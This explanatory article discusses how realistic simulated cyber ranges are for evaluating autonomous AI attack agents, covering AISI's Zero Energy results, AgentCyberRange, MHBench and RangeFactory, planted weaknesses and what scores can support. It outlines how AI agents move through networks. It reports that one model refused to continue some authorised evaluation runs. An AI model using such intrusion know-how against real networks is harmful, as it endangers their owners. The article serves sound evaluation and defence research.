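# How realistic are simulated networks for testing autonomous attack agents?

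## What a simulated attack network is and what its results are used to claim

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people build to practise attacking and defending it. Ranges come from security training, but AI evaluators now use them to test attack agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out an intrusion without a human directing each step. The evaluators place an agent inside a range and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, runs several ranges. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken its hardest one, Zero Energy, in every run that finished, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

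Whether a company can learn anything about its own network from that result depends on what the range reproduces and what the company wants to conclude.

### The course of an intrusion

Attackers usually start outside the network and look for a weakness, such as a software vulnerability or a misconfiguration, in the machines and services that the organisation exposes to the internet. If they exploit one successfully, they gain a foothold, meaning access to one machine or position inside the network. A foothold is seldom useful in itself, because a public web server rarely holds sensitive data such as payroll records. So attackers collect information and passwords, raise their privileges, and move from the first machine or account to others, which is called lateral movement. They continue until they reach their objective, which may be a set of files or control of the whole network. The chain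 of weaknesses that leads from start to objective is called the attack path.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of open ranges from Fudan University, divides an attack into two main stages, breaking in through web applications and everything that follows the foothold, and tests them separately. Many evaluations start from "assumed compromise", meaning that the agent is given a foothold at the start, so they don't measure its ability to break in.

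The network consists of workstations, servers and the connections between them. Administrators divide it into segments and restrict the traffic between them, so that a machine in the public-facing outer zone can reach only a few machines further in. Liu and colleagues built their ranges in such layers. They included systems that a company would run, such as wikis and tools for building and releasing software. They also added services with no weaknesses, because most of the services an attacker tries on a real network can't be broken into.

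Most companies that use Windows machines also use Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users, computers and groups, which controls who can log in where. A domain is the part of the network that one such directory covers, domain controllers are the servers that run it, and a forest is a collection of domains under a common structure. Anyone who gains administrator rights over a domain controls practically every Windows machine in it. Zero Energy has three forests, for the corporate, management and research sides of a fictional company. The agents' objective was to recover the scrambled password that Windows stores for the research domain's built-in administrator.

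### From puzzles to live networks

"Simulated" can describe very different test environments. The most abstract is the capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a vulnerable target. CTFs are easy to score, because the flag is either right or wrong, and they can run in lightweight containers. A full range needs a virtual machine (a complete computer run in software) for each host, and *CTF as a Service* (2026) gives this overhead as a reason for keeping contests off the large range platforms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But even expert puzzles test skills in isolation, as AISI notes, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

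A software simulator models the attack chain without running real machines or services. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) defines such an environment as a triple ⟨S, A, R⟩ of states S, actions A and a reward function R. The agent is a policy π: S → A, which picks an action for every state. A state might record which hosts the attacker has found and which it controls. "Exploit host 4" is a single action that doesn't require anyone to write an exploit, because the simulator looks up whether the action succeeds or draws the result at random.

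This abstraction makes simulators fast. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, needs a huge number of runs, and Drašar, Ruman and colleagues, in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, consider that volume infeasible on real networks or on reasonably complex virtual ones. In Yawning Titan, one of the simulators they describe, a host is little more than a marker for "compromised" or "not compromised". Microsoft's CyberBattleSim has more detail and focuses on lateral movement after a breach. CybORG models the network as a finite state machine for training, then moves the agents to an emulated network for a more realistic check. But an agent in a simulator can make only the moves that the designers wrote into it, so it will never find a weakness they did not think of.

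An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so the agent types real commands and gets real error messages back. This is what AI evaluators mostly mean by a cyber range. Examples include AISI's The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and the eight AgentCyberRange networks, which have 156 internal hosts in total. Because the software is real, agents can do things the builders never planned for. Liu and colleagues' agents found valid vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular AI application.

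Emulation takes time and money, though, and few emulated networks exist. *RangeFactory* (2026), a project to build ranges automatically, criticises multi-host benchmarks for relying on a small, fixed set of networks. Virtual machines also don't reproduce everything. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

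A staging copy is more realistic still. Software teams keep a second deployment of their production system for testing changes, and an evaluator can run an agent on it. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI did this with its own research platform. The agent began with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach data it wasn't authorised to see. One model found a five-step attack path to other users' data for under £150 in usage fees. The copy had the same detection systems as production, so the exercise tested those too. A basic alerting product flagged nothing, and a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour. No real data was at risk, and the engineers could apply what they learned to the production system. But a staging copy has few or no people doing their ordinary work in it, it represents one organisation's design, and outsiders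 cannot rerun the test.

Testing on a live network leaves nothing out, but an agent's mistakes there hurt real people, and Saika and colleagues call live evaluation costly and unsafe. Live tests are also harder to repeat and interpret. An evaluator can reset a range and run it twelve times from the same starting point, which isn't possible with a working company's network. If the agent fails on a live network, there may be no way to tell whether it missed an attack path or whether none existed. When the builders of a range have planted weaknesses for the agent to find, they know that a path existed.

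### Five things people conclude from a result

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, not on the test alone, and that a wider gap between what is measured and what is claimed calls for more evidence. For example, results from Zero Energy could be used to support any of five claims: that an agent can do the task there, that it can do it on real networks, that it cannot do it, that it is better than another agent, or that capability is growing at a given rate.

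A result can be used to claim only that an agent can succeed on the range where it was tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. This claim depends on internal validity, not on whether the range resembles any real company. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains internal validity as whether one can credit an observed difference only to the thing under study. On a range, that means whether the agent succeeded through skill at the task the builders meant to set.

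The Zero Energy runs show that the models could take over the network from the inside, but not that they could have broken into it. A setup error in the range's router let them reach protected internal services that they should have had to work their way towards. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's verdict that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. A success can also show less than it seems to if the model has seen the material before. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities, OpenAI worried that this might have happened and built a new set of 20 more recent ones.

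The claim that an agent can do this on real networks requires external validity, meaning that the finding holds in other settings. For a range, that depends on fidelity in the respects that affect the outcome. The absence of defenders matters in a way that incorrect company logos do not. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. It also had no real users, no cloud identity provider and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the runs measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get the released products to do.

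These gaps bias the result in both directions, since a security team would have made the attack harder, while neglected old servers and careless users would probably have made it easier. That may explain the position of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design. Help Net Security reports its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. Both statements can be true because plenty of real networks are in worse shape than Zero Energy.

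Developers who argue that a model is safe to release want to claim that it cannot carry out an attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out the reasoning for cyberattacks. Developers cannot directly show that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities, so they show instead that it failed a particular set of tasks. This supports their claim only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real world, and the template makes developers state and defend that as a separate claim.

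A test needs to be realistic about how much effort an attacker would put in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI cautioned that it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). Changes in setup have made a large difference before. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

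This is why a success and a failure are not equally informative. Statistically they are symmetric, since twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence, and twelve failures would put it below about 22%. But both figures hold only for the setup tested. One setup in which an agent does something is enough to show that it can, whereas showing that it cannot requires a claim about every setup a determined attacker might try, and no evaluator has tried them all. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that tests establish lower bounds on capability and never upper bounds. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) could call this a commonplace of the field. AISI described its findings on the two Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

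If an agent fails despite a large token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one run), good tools and many attempts, that is still evidence that it can't do the task, and much better evidence than a failure after a single low-effort attempt. Where the agent failed also matters. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that AISI built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part, so AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

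The two kinds of claim also need ranges that err in opposite directions. A claim of capability needs a range harder than most real networks, because success there carries over to easier ones, while success on a soft range is weak evidence about hard networks. A claim of inability needs a soft range. Sol's failure against a hardened network doesn't show that a company with a poorly maintained one is safe.

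Some results are used to claim that one agent is better than another. This comparison often needs less realism because both agents face the same flaws in the range, provided they also get the same token budget and tools. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Readers can use that comparison even if they doubt that the simulated network resembles their own.

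But the ranking of agents can change with the environment. Saika and colleagues trained attack policies in a simulator called CyberWheel and moved them to other simulators without retraining. They compared a version that translated between simulators by fixed rules with one that added a learned component to align the two simulators' data. In CyberWheel, the rule-based version won 99.1% of episodes and the other won 60.5%. In a simulator called NetSecGame, they were nearly level, at 47.4% and 45.2%. In CyberBattleSim, the rule-based version won none of its 20 episodes and the other won all of them. These were small trained policies, and large language models may well be less brittle. Still, anyone who had tested only in CyberWheel would have chosen the wrong version for CyberBattleSim. A fair comparison needs an environment whose particular demands don't favor one agent, and testing in a single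 environment can't show whether they do.

Comparing models also requires a range of the right difficulty. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates don't show which is better. They can still be compared on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

To claim that *capability is growing at a given rate*, an evaluator needs to use the same test over a long period, with scores that still have room to rise or fall, and put the same effort into every model. AISI's chart for The Last Ones follows some older models only to 10 million tokens and the newest to 100 million. Scores kept rising with the token budget, so comparing the end points would mistake part of the effect of a larger budget for progress. Extrapolating the trend requires a further assumption, and Barnett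 and Thiergart doubt that tests of present models can reliably forecast what later ones will do.

AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models or show a trend. Zero Energy took five months to build and was meant to stay difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. When one model scores zero on a range and the next two score 100%, the result shows that something changed between them, but it can't be used to measure a rate of improvement. According to Infobae, AISI now expects that at this pace models may be able to solve new ranges before their builders have finished them.

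## Building the simulated company network

Builders of a cyber range trade cost against repeatability and fidelity at every step, and labour costs can be high. In *AEGIS*, a paper from the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber range, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that experts spent up to 30 person-months on two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise that trains people to defend networks.

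Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange in June 2026. It is a useful example because anyone can download it and see how it was built. Its break-in tests use 15 real web applications, which agents attack one at a time. The benchmark's total of 110 vulnerabilities covers only these applications, not the weaknesses in its eight company networks.

### Choosing an organisation and drawing its network

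A company that tests its own defences can copy its own network. Other builders have to work from public information, which is scarce because companies keep their network layouts secret. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Incalmo* when they built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They based some on published accounts of real attacks, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers broke into two web servers, found passwords stored in plain text and used them to take data from 48 databases. Other MHBench networks follow reference designs from Cisco and IBM, or shapes used in earlier research, such as a star or a chain.

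A network copied from an incident report has weaknesses that a real company once had. But public reports cover attacks that succeeded and drew an investigation, so they're a poor guide to the average company. SpecterOps, a security firm that helped AISI build ranges, says it uses attack paths that its consultants have followed in clients' networks. Those paths sound more typical of ordinary companies, but the claim comes from the firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, and outsiders can't check it.

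The builder then divides the network into segments. Each AgentCyberRange network has 15 to 23 hosts in three to seven segments. Only a few "pivot" hosts connect to more than one segment, so an agent has to take over a pivot before it can reach the hosts behind it.

An evaluation is more informative if it uses several network layouts. Singer and colleagues used 40, of which they designed 10 by hand and generated 30 with a program. Their attack system, Incalmo, failed in only three of them, and all three required the agent to scan for targets from the outside and then again from the inside. The model didn't seem to account for the same scan giving different results from a different place. An evaluator with a single layout could easily have missed this weakness, or could have seen only failures.

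Adding hosts makes a network harder mainly by giving the agent more to search. In AgentCyberRange, 43 of the 156 hosts are on the attack paths and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. The decoys affected the results because agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. *RangeFactory* puts each attack path into four networks of different sizes, which makes it possible to measure this effect. If an agent completes the path in the smallest network but repeatedly fails in the largest, the surrounding machines are the likely reason.

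### Containers, virtual machines and software versions

Liu and colleagues made every host a Docker container, which packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on. Containers therefore use few resources and start quickly. The researchers ran all their experiments on one server with 32 processor cores and 247 GiB of memory, which a university department can afford.

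Containers on a Linux server can't run a Windows domain, so AgentCyberRange leaves out Windows domain attacks. A builder who wants Active Directory needs virtual machines, which add overhead. The CIDeX network ran on virtual machines and had 30 Windows desktops, seven Windows servers, four Linux servers and five network appliances.

GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is a public practice network of deliberately misconfigured Windows machines. Among the testbeds compared in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, GOAD is closest to a real company's Active Directory in its layout and the variety of possible attacks. Using it saves evaluators from having to design a Windows domain. But GOAD has been public for years, so its solutions may be in a model's training data. MHBench will have the same problem. Singer and colleagues expect AI developers to train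 on it once it is public, and they propose keeping some future networks secret.

The word "simulation" can confuse builders comparing platforms. *ARCeR* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) summarises categories from the US standards agency NIST, in which a "simulation" range runs on virtual machines and an "emulation" range turns physical equipment into a closed network. AI evaluators would call the first kind an emulated network. NIST also has a category for "overlay" ranges, which run on an organisation's actual network equipment. These are more realistic, but the hardware is expensive and an attack could damage the real network.

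Builders can host a range on their own servers or rent machines in the cloud. Owned servers cost little per run once installed, and they're easier to disconnect from the internet. Rented machines make it easier to run many copies at once, which helps when an evaluation needs dozens of attempts. SpecterOps hosts copies of a range as a paid service.

The builder also has to keep every program at an exact version, because an automatic update can remove the weakness that the attack path depends on. Old versions can be hard to get. RangeFactory started with 257 ready-made vulnerable environments, but 18 were unusable because files had gone missing or the software behaved unreliably. Keeping private copies of the installers is safer than downloading them for each build.

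### Accounts, permissions and data

Attackers can compromise many hosts without exploiting any software vulnerability. One scenario that human experts wrote for CIDeX imitated a criminal gang and compromised 28 hosts, and Tung and colleagues found that it used no known software vulnerability. It relied on how Active Directory handles accounts and permissions. A range with one administrator account per machine can't reproduce this kind of attack.

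Builders create users, groups and accounts for automated services, then add mistakes that real administrators make, such as giving a service more permissions than it needs or using one password on two machines. MHBench includes passwords stored in plain text, as Equifax's were. Every such mistake connects two parts of the network, and the builder should record each one, because an accidental connection can let an attacker skip most of the attack path.

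The machines also need enough content that an agent has to search through it. In one AgentCyberRange network, the attack path requires the agent to search a company wiki for information that gives it access to the company's source code. None of the six agents completed this path without hints. They broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found what they needed. If the wiki had contained only one page with the password on it, almost any agent would have passed, and the test wouldn't have exposed this weakness.

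A language model can write hundreds of believable documents faster than a person can, but someone still has to check that names, dates and projects are consistent across machines. Users who log in and open emails are harder to imitate than files, and many ranges don't simulate them.

### The starting position and the objective

In AgentCyberRange's network tasks, the agent works from a separate container with standard attack tools. It receives only the addresses of the entry machines, so it has to break into one of them first, even though AgentCyberRange calls these tasks "post-exploitation". Evaluators can make the task easier by giving the agent a map of the network, or both the map and a list of specific weaknesses.

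A program must be able to check whether the agent met its objective. In 10 of MHBench's 40 networks, the agent must copy important files out of the network, and in the other 30 it must gain full control of particular hosts. Liu and colleagues ask the agent to leave a marker file on every host it takes over. If the task requires administrator rights, the marker must go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A program regularly checks the hosts for these markers, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

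For the web applications, the program checks whether the attack had a real effect, such as revealing a random string that the builders stored in a database. It also checks that the agent attacked the intended part of the application, because otherwise an agent could get credit for one vulnerability by exploiting another of the same type. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such strict checks can miss partial progress and valid routes that nobody anticipated.

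### Scripting the build

The builder then writes the design as code. Singer and colleagues used Python and Ansible, a tool that sets up machines from written instructions, on the cloud software OpenStack. AgentCyberRange comes with a set of programs called Cage. For each attempt, Cage starts a separate copy of the target, waits until its services respond, and launches the agent with a fixed task and step limit. It records every exchange with the model and cleans up afterwards.

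Cage also records why each run ended, since a login failure or a crashed service can otherwise look like an agent's lack of skill. A small adapter for each agent handles the differences between products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so evaluators can add a new agent without changing the range.

A builder can save a snapshot of every virtual machine and restore it before each run instead of rebuilding from scripts. Snapshots restore quickly and preserve the exact state, but the certificates and trial licences inside them still expire. Scripts avoid this, but they may fetch newer software unless the builder has fixed every version. AgentCyberRange has a similar but minor problem because its agents may download extra tools from the internet during a run. Two runs some months apart can therefore start from the same network and still use different tools. An open internet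 connection also makes the range harder to isolate.

Scripts let other researchers change a network as well as rerun it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment on eight MHBench scenarios, two of which had AI defenders added. One of these two, EquifaxSmall, had only six hosts, while the smallest network that Singer and colleagues describe has 22. Comparing results "on MHBench" therefore requires checking which networks each study used.

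### What six agents scored on AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and an agent program, all older than the Astra models. Each combination had three attempts at every task, and each attempt was limited to two hours and to 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network. The scores below are for runs without hints. "Average" is the mean success rate over the three attempts, and "any" counts a target if at least one attempt succeeded.

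| Model and agent program | Web, average | Web, any | Networks, average | Networks, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
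| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network scores seem to count only targets on the attack paths, not all 156 hosts, since GPT-5.5's percentages work out as fractions of 41 (31.7% is 13 out of 41). Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 network runs for safety reasons, and the researchers left those runs out of its score.

With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5's average rose to 33.0% on the web applications and 46.3% on the networks. On the web applications, nearly all of the gain came from telling it which pages were vulnerable. That fits its results without hints, when it found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the home page but only 11% of those six away. On the networks, a map alone made little difference.

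MHBench's results look very different, partly because its main measure of success is easier to meet. Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the agent gets at least one important file or host in any of five attempts. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 with an expert's prompt and a command line succeeded in three of the 40 networks. It succeeded in 37 with Incalmo, which let it choose high-level tasks and left most of the detailed work to conventional programs. Even with Incalmo, it captured every important target in only nine networks. The 37 out of 40 on MHBench therefore can't be compared directly with the 31.7% on AgentCyberRange.

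Singer and colleagues calculated that testing nine attack systems with ten models, five times on each of the 40 networks, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. They tested only two systems on all 40 networks and made most other comparisons on 10.

### Generating ranges automatically

Automation can reduce the work of building a range, if not of running it. ARCeR turns a plain-language description of a range into the configuration file that a range platform needs. It gives a language model access to the platform's manual and sends each draft to a program that checks the syntax. If there are errors, the model tries again. Lupinacci and colleagues tested ARCeR on 20 descriptions written by experts, and it produced a valid file for 18 of them within three tries. Without the manual search and the checker, the same kind of model had failed on all 10 descriptions in a simpler set.

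When experts read the 18 files, they found that five didn't match the description. Three had minor errors, such as a wrong username. The other two had more serious errors, because an important feature such as a simulated attack was not set up properly. A range can start without any error message and still not match its design, so someone has to compare the two.

ARCeR starts from a description, while RangeFactory starts from single vulnerable programs and joins them into attack paths. RangeFactory's agents first attack each program alone and record what the attack needs and what it provides. A weakness that only lets an attacker read files, for example, can't come before one that requires the attacker to run commands. RangeFactory uses these records to discard combinations that can't work, which left 1,840 of the 23,789 proposed.

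The resulting benchmark has 1,148 ranges but only 287 different attack paths, each in four network sizes. Every range uses one of five basic layouts, and every path runs through exactly three vulnerable machines. Generated ranges like these are good for measuring how often agents get stuck after the first machine, which happened in 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that got that far. They can't replace a handmade network in which the agent has to work out how accounts, documents and machines are connected.

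### Checking that the range works and can be solved

An agent's failure is hard to interpret if the attack path was broken. The easiest check is to confirm that every machine starts and every service responds. Some builders check the design earlier. Lupinacci and colleagues describe a framework that translates a range's specification into a logic problem, which a solver uses to check whether all the requirements can be met together. This catches contradictions, but it doesn't show that anyone can carry out the attack.

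Someone has to execute the whole attack path to confirm that a range works in practice. RangeFactory gave an agent working instructions for each weakness and an hour to complete the full attack, while a program checked objectives that the agent couldn't see. Of the 1,840 candidate ranges, which had all looked correct on paper, only 1,148 (62.4%) passed. The cause of a failure may often be small, such as a firewall that blocks a connection the attack needs, or a tool missing from the machine the agent has taken over.

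Some of the rejected ranges may have been solvable, since the checking agent can make mistakes. This biases the benchmark, which keeps only the ranges that an AI agent has solved with instructions. A human expert might have solved some of the others, and those could be the ones that AI agents find hardest.

Tung and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks large existing networks. It has full access to every machine, which an attacker would not have. It first lists the software on each host and tests which machines can connect to which. Then it searches for published attacks on that software and tries each one from a machine in the same segment as the target, so that a firewall between segments can't block the attack. AEGIS confirms a success by looking for a file on the target through the virtualisation software, rather than relying on the model's own report.

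AEGIS then looks for a complete path. If H is the set of hosts, Ω = H × {priv, unpriv} contains every command session an attacker could have, with or without administrator rights. The set s ⊆ Ω contains the sessions the attacker currently holds. Each attack is a tuple (exec, conn, result, p), which lists the sessions and connections it needs, the sessions it should add, and a confidence p that it will work. The search starts with only the attacker's own machine and ends when s includes the goal.

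AEGIS can't try attacks in every order because it carries out each one for real, which takes 10 to 20 minutes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly tries promising branches but returns to others when an attack fails. On the 46-host CIDeX network, it found and completed a path to the domain controller. Testing each attack alone first also helps with repairs. If an attack works alone but fails as part of the path, the builder should check the connections and accounts before suspecting the vulnerable program.

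Running an ordinary attack agent is a much weaker check. Tung and colleagues ran two existing agents three times each on the same network, and neither reached lateral movement, although a path existed. But AEGIS's paths depended mostly on known software vulnerabilities, so it could not have confirmed the criminal scenario that abused Active Directory.

A completed attack proves that a range can be solved, but not that it is free of unintended shortcuts. Before the exercise, AEGIS found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that nobody had intended. Zero Energy's router error was the same kind of mistake, and AISI's builders missed it. Builders should scan the finished network from the agent's exact starting position and compare what they can reach with what the plan allows. They should repeat this check and the full attack after a reset and after every change to the range.

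### Recording what was left out

Cloud identity services are among the most common omissions. Many companies let a provider such as Microsoft manage their logins, and a builder can't install that service on a private server. To include it, the range would need real accounts with the provider and an internet connection, which would make the range harder to isolate.

Legacy systems are difficult to simulate because, in a real company, they have usually collected years of forgotten accounts and special exceptions that few builders would think to invent. The old software itself is often easier to find, and RangeFactory's vulnerabilities go back to 2010.

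Money is mostly what limits the size of a simulated network. None of the networks described here has more than 50 hosts, while a large company has thousands. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* cites the limited scale and complexity of such benchmarks as reasons not to generalize from them to large company networks. It also mentions that real networks keep changing, while a range usually stays as its builders left it.

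A list of omissions is more useful if it includes how each one probably affects the score. The list below is an example for AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues name the first three omissions, but the effects are estimates that an evaluator would have to defend.

| Left out | Probable effect on an agent's score | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Windows domains | Unclear, since a domain adds both barriers and common mistakes | The agent can take over a typical office network |
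| Cloud identity services | Unclear, for the same reason | The agent can reach a company's cloud data |
| Phishing and other deception | Lowers it, by removing an easy way in | An agent that failed could not have got in |
| Thousands of other machines | Raises it, by making the search shorter | The agent can find its way through a large company |

The record should also include the range's version and any protection the builders switched off to make the range run. If they correct an error later, they should give the range a new version number and say which earlier results the error affects.

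## Why planted weaknesses change success rates

In most ranges, the builders plant weaknesses for the agent to find. This makes runs easier to score and interpret, but agents usually succeed more often than they would on a real network. However, a range with a single planted attack path can be harder than a neglected real network with several.

### How planting raises scores

On a real network, an agent may fail because there is nothing within its reach to exploit. A planted attack path removes that possibility. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "presumption of guilt" in security benchmarks, which test agents only against machines that the builders have made vulnerable. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that earlier work on multi-step ranges left open how agents would perform where "vulnerability density is not guaranteed".

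The agent may also know that a path exists, either because its instructions imply it or because the setup looks like a test. This affects how long it keeps looking. Someone attacking a real network has to decide whether to give up, and every hour without a result makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. An agent that knows a path exists can instead infer that it overlooked something and go back. An evaluator could measure this effect by running the same range twice, telling the agent once that there is a way through and once that there may not be.

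Many planted weaknesses are also in the model's training data, an overlap researchers call contamination. Builders like to use published vulnerabilities because they can get the affected software and a working attack to test it with. *RangeFactory* uses only published ones, and Liu, Huang and colleagues took their 17 single-machine tasks from public practice platforms. The training data may include the official description of a vulnerability, a working attack, and someone's account of solving the same exercise.

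Contamination doesn't always make a result wrong. Real attackers also use published vulnerabilities against companies that haven't installed the fix, and a model that remembers those vulnerabilities can do the same. The score is misleading if someone takes it as evidence that the model can handle weaknesses nobody has described, or if the model has memorised the solution to that particular range. The record of a run may not show whether the model remembered an attack or worked it out, because the commands can be the same either way.

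Planted weaknesses are also likely to be denser than natural ones. Even counting its decoys, AgentCyberRange has 43 of its internal hosts, or 28%, on an attack path. In a company with 5,000 machines, 43 hosts would be less than 1%, so an agent would meet far more dead ends. In RangeFactory's tests, agents needed more interactions to work through larger networks.

Builders also tend to choose weaknesses that they expect someone to find, whereas natural weaknesses aren't selected at all. Liu and colleagues excluded web vulnerabilities from AgentCyberRange if exploiting them required knowledge of hidden source code, which is a sensible way to keep impossible tasks out of a benchmark. Liu, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that many human experts had attempted, with success rates from 30% to 86%, so their set leaves out tasks that nearly all experts fail. In one of Mamun and colleagues' scenarios,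 the agent has to recover the password to an administrator's archive using a custom word list, which works only because the password is on the list.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how much these effects could matter. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that an agent solves 90% of ranges with a familiar attack path, meaning one that resembles public exercises. The real networks it might attack are a mixture:

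| Kind of network | Share of real networks | Agent's success rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a familiar path | 60% | 90% | 54 points |
| Has only an unfamiliar path | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Has no path within reach | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

If pᵢ is the share of networks of kind i and sᵢ is the agent's success rate on them, the expected success rate is

P = Σ pᵢsᵢ = (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.60.

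The agent therefore scores 90% on the range and 60% on real networks. Of the 30-point difference, 21 points come from networks where the only path is unfamiliar, and nine come from networks with no path. With these figures, an evaluator who added some unsolvable ranges but kept using familiar weaknesses would correct less than a third of the error.

The model also shows how a range can hide a difference between agents. A second agent might also solve 90% of the familiar paths but 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Its expected rate on real networks would be 72%, but a range with only familiar paths would score the two agents equally.

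The first agent fails on 40% of real networks. In three-quarters of those failures, a path exists and the agent misses it, so a failed attack doesn't show that a company has nothing to fix.

### When planting lowers scores

Builders often plant one attack path and close any others they notice, because a shortcut would spoil the test. Real administrators don't systematically close attack paths, and a neglected network may have many, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

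Suppose that a range has a single path and an agent finds it 30% of the time. The agent's score is 30%. Now suppose that a neglected company network has five paths of the same difficulty, and that finding or missing one has no effect on the chances of finding the others. The agent fails only if it misses all five, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 83%.

This example is also illustrative, and its weakest assumption is that the paths are independent. An agent that never searches shared folders will miss every path that runs through one. If all five paths depend on the same skill, the agent's success rate could stay at 30%, so the true rate for such a network would probably lie between 30% and 83%. The 83% figure also applies only if the agent has enough time and tokens to try all five paths. If it runs out of tokens after two, its chance of success is 51%, even if the paths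 are independent.

Scoring that counts only the planned targets can add to this bias, because it misses other ways in that would have worked just as well for a real attacker.

An evaluator therefore can't correct a range score by subtracting a fixed percentage. The same score may overstate an agent's chance of success against a company with a well-maintained network, where there may be no attack path at all, and understate it against a company with a neglected one.

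### Planted and natural flaws in program code

Researchers have compared planted and natural weaknesses mainly in program code. Much of the older work concerns fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Comparing fuzzers requires software with known bugs, and inserting bugs automatically takes much less work than collecting natural ones.

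Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested whether inserted bugs are a good substitute for natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for about 733,000 processor-hours. The fuzzers found 3,421 inserted bugs. The same software also had at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

Part of this result comes from the setup. Most of the natural bugs would show up reliably only with a memory checker, which the researchers didn't use. Another 17 known bugs, all in the network tool tcpdump, require start-up options that the experiment didn't use. Some of the software had also been through years of security testing, so other people had probably already found the easy natural bugs, whereas the planted bugs were new.

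Even so, the inserted bugs were unusually easy for fuzzers to reach. In three programs that also had known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs were at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two natural bugs in one of these programs were behind at least two functions that fuzzers didn't easily reach. This difference arose because the insertion tool follows a working input through the program and can place bugs only along that route. Otherwise, it couldn't be sure that anyone could trigger them. Range builders who insist on a proven solution have a similar problem.

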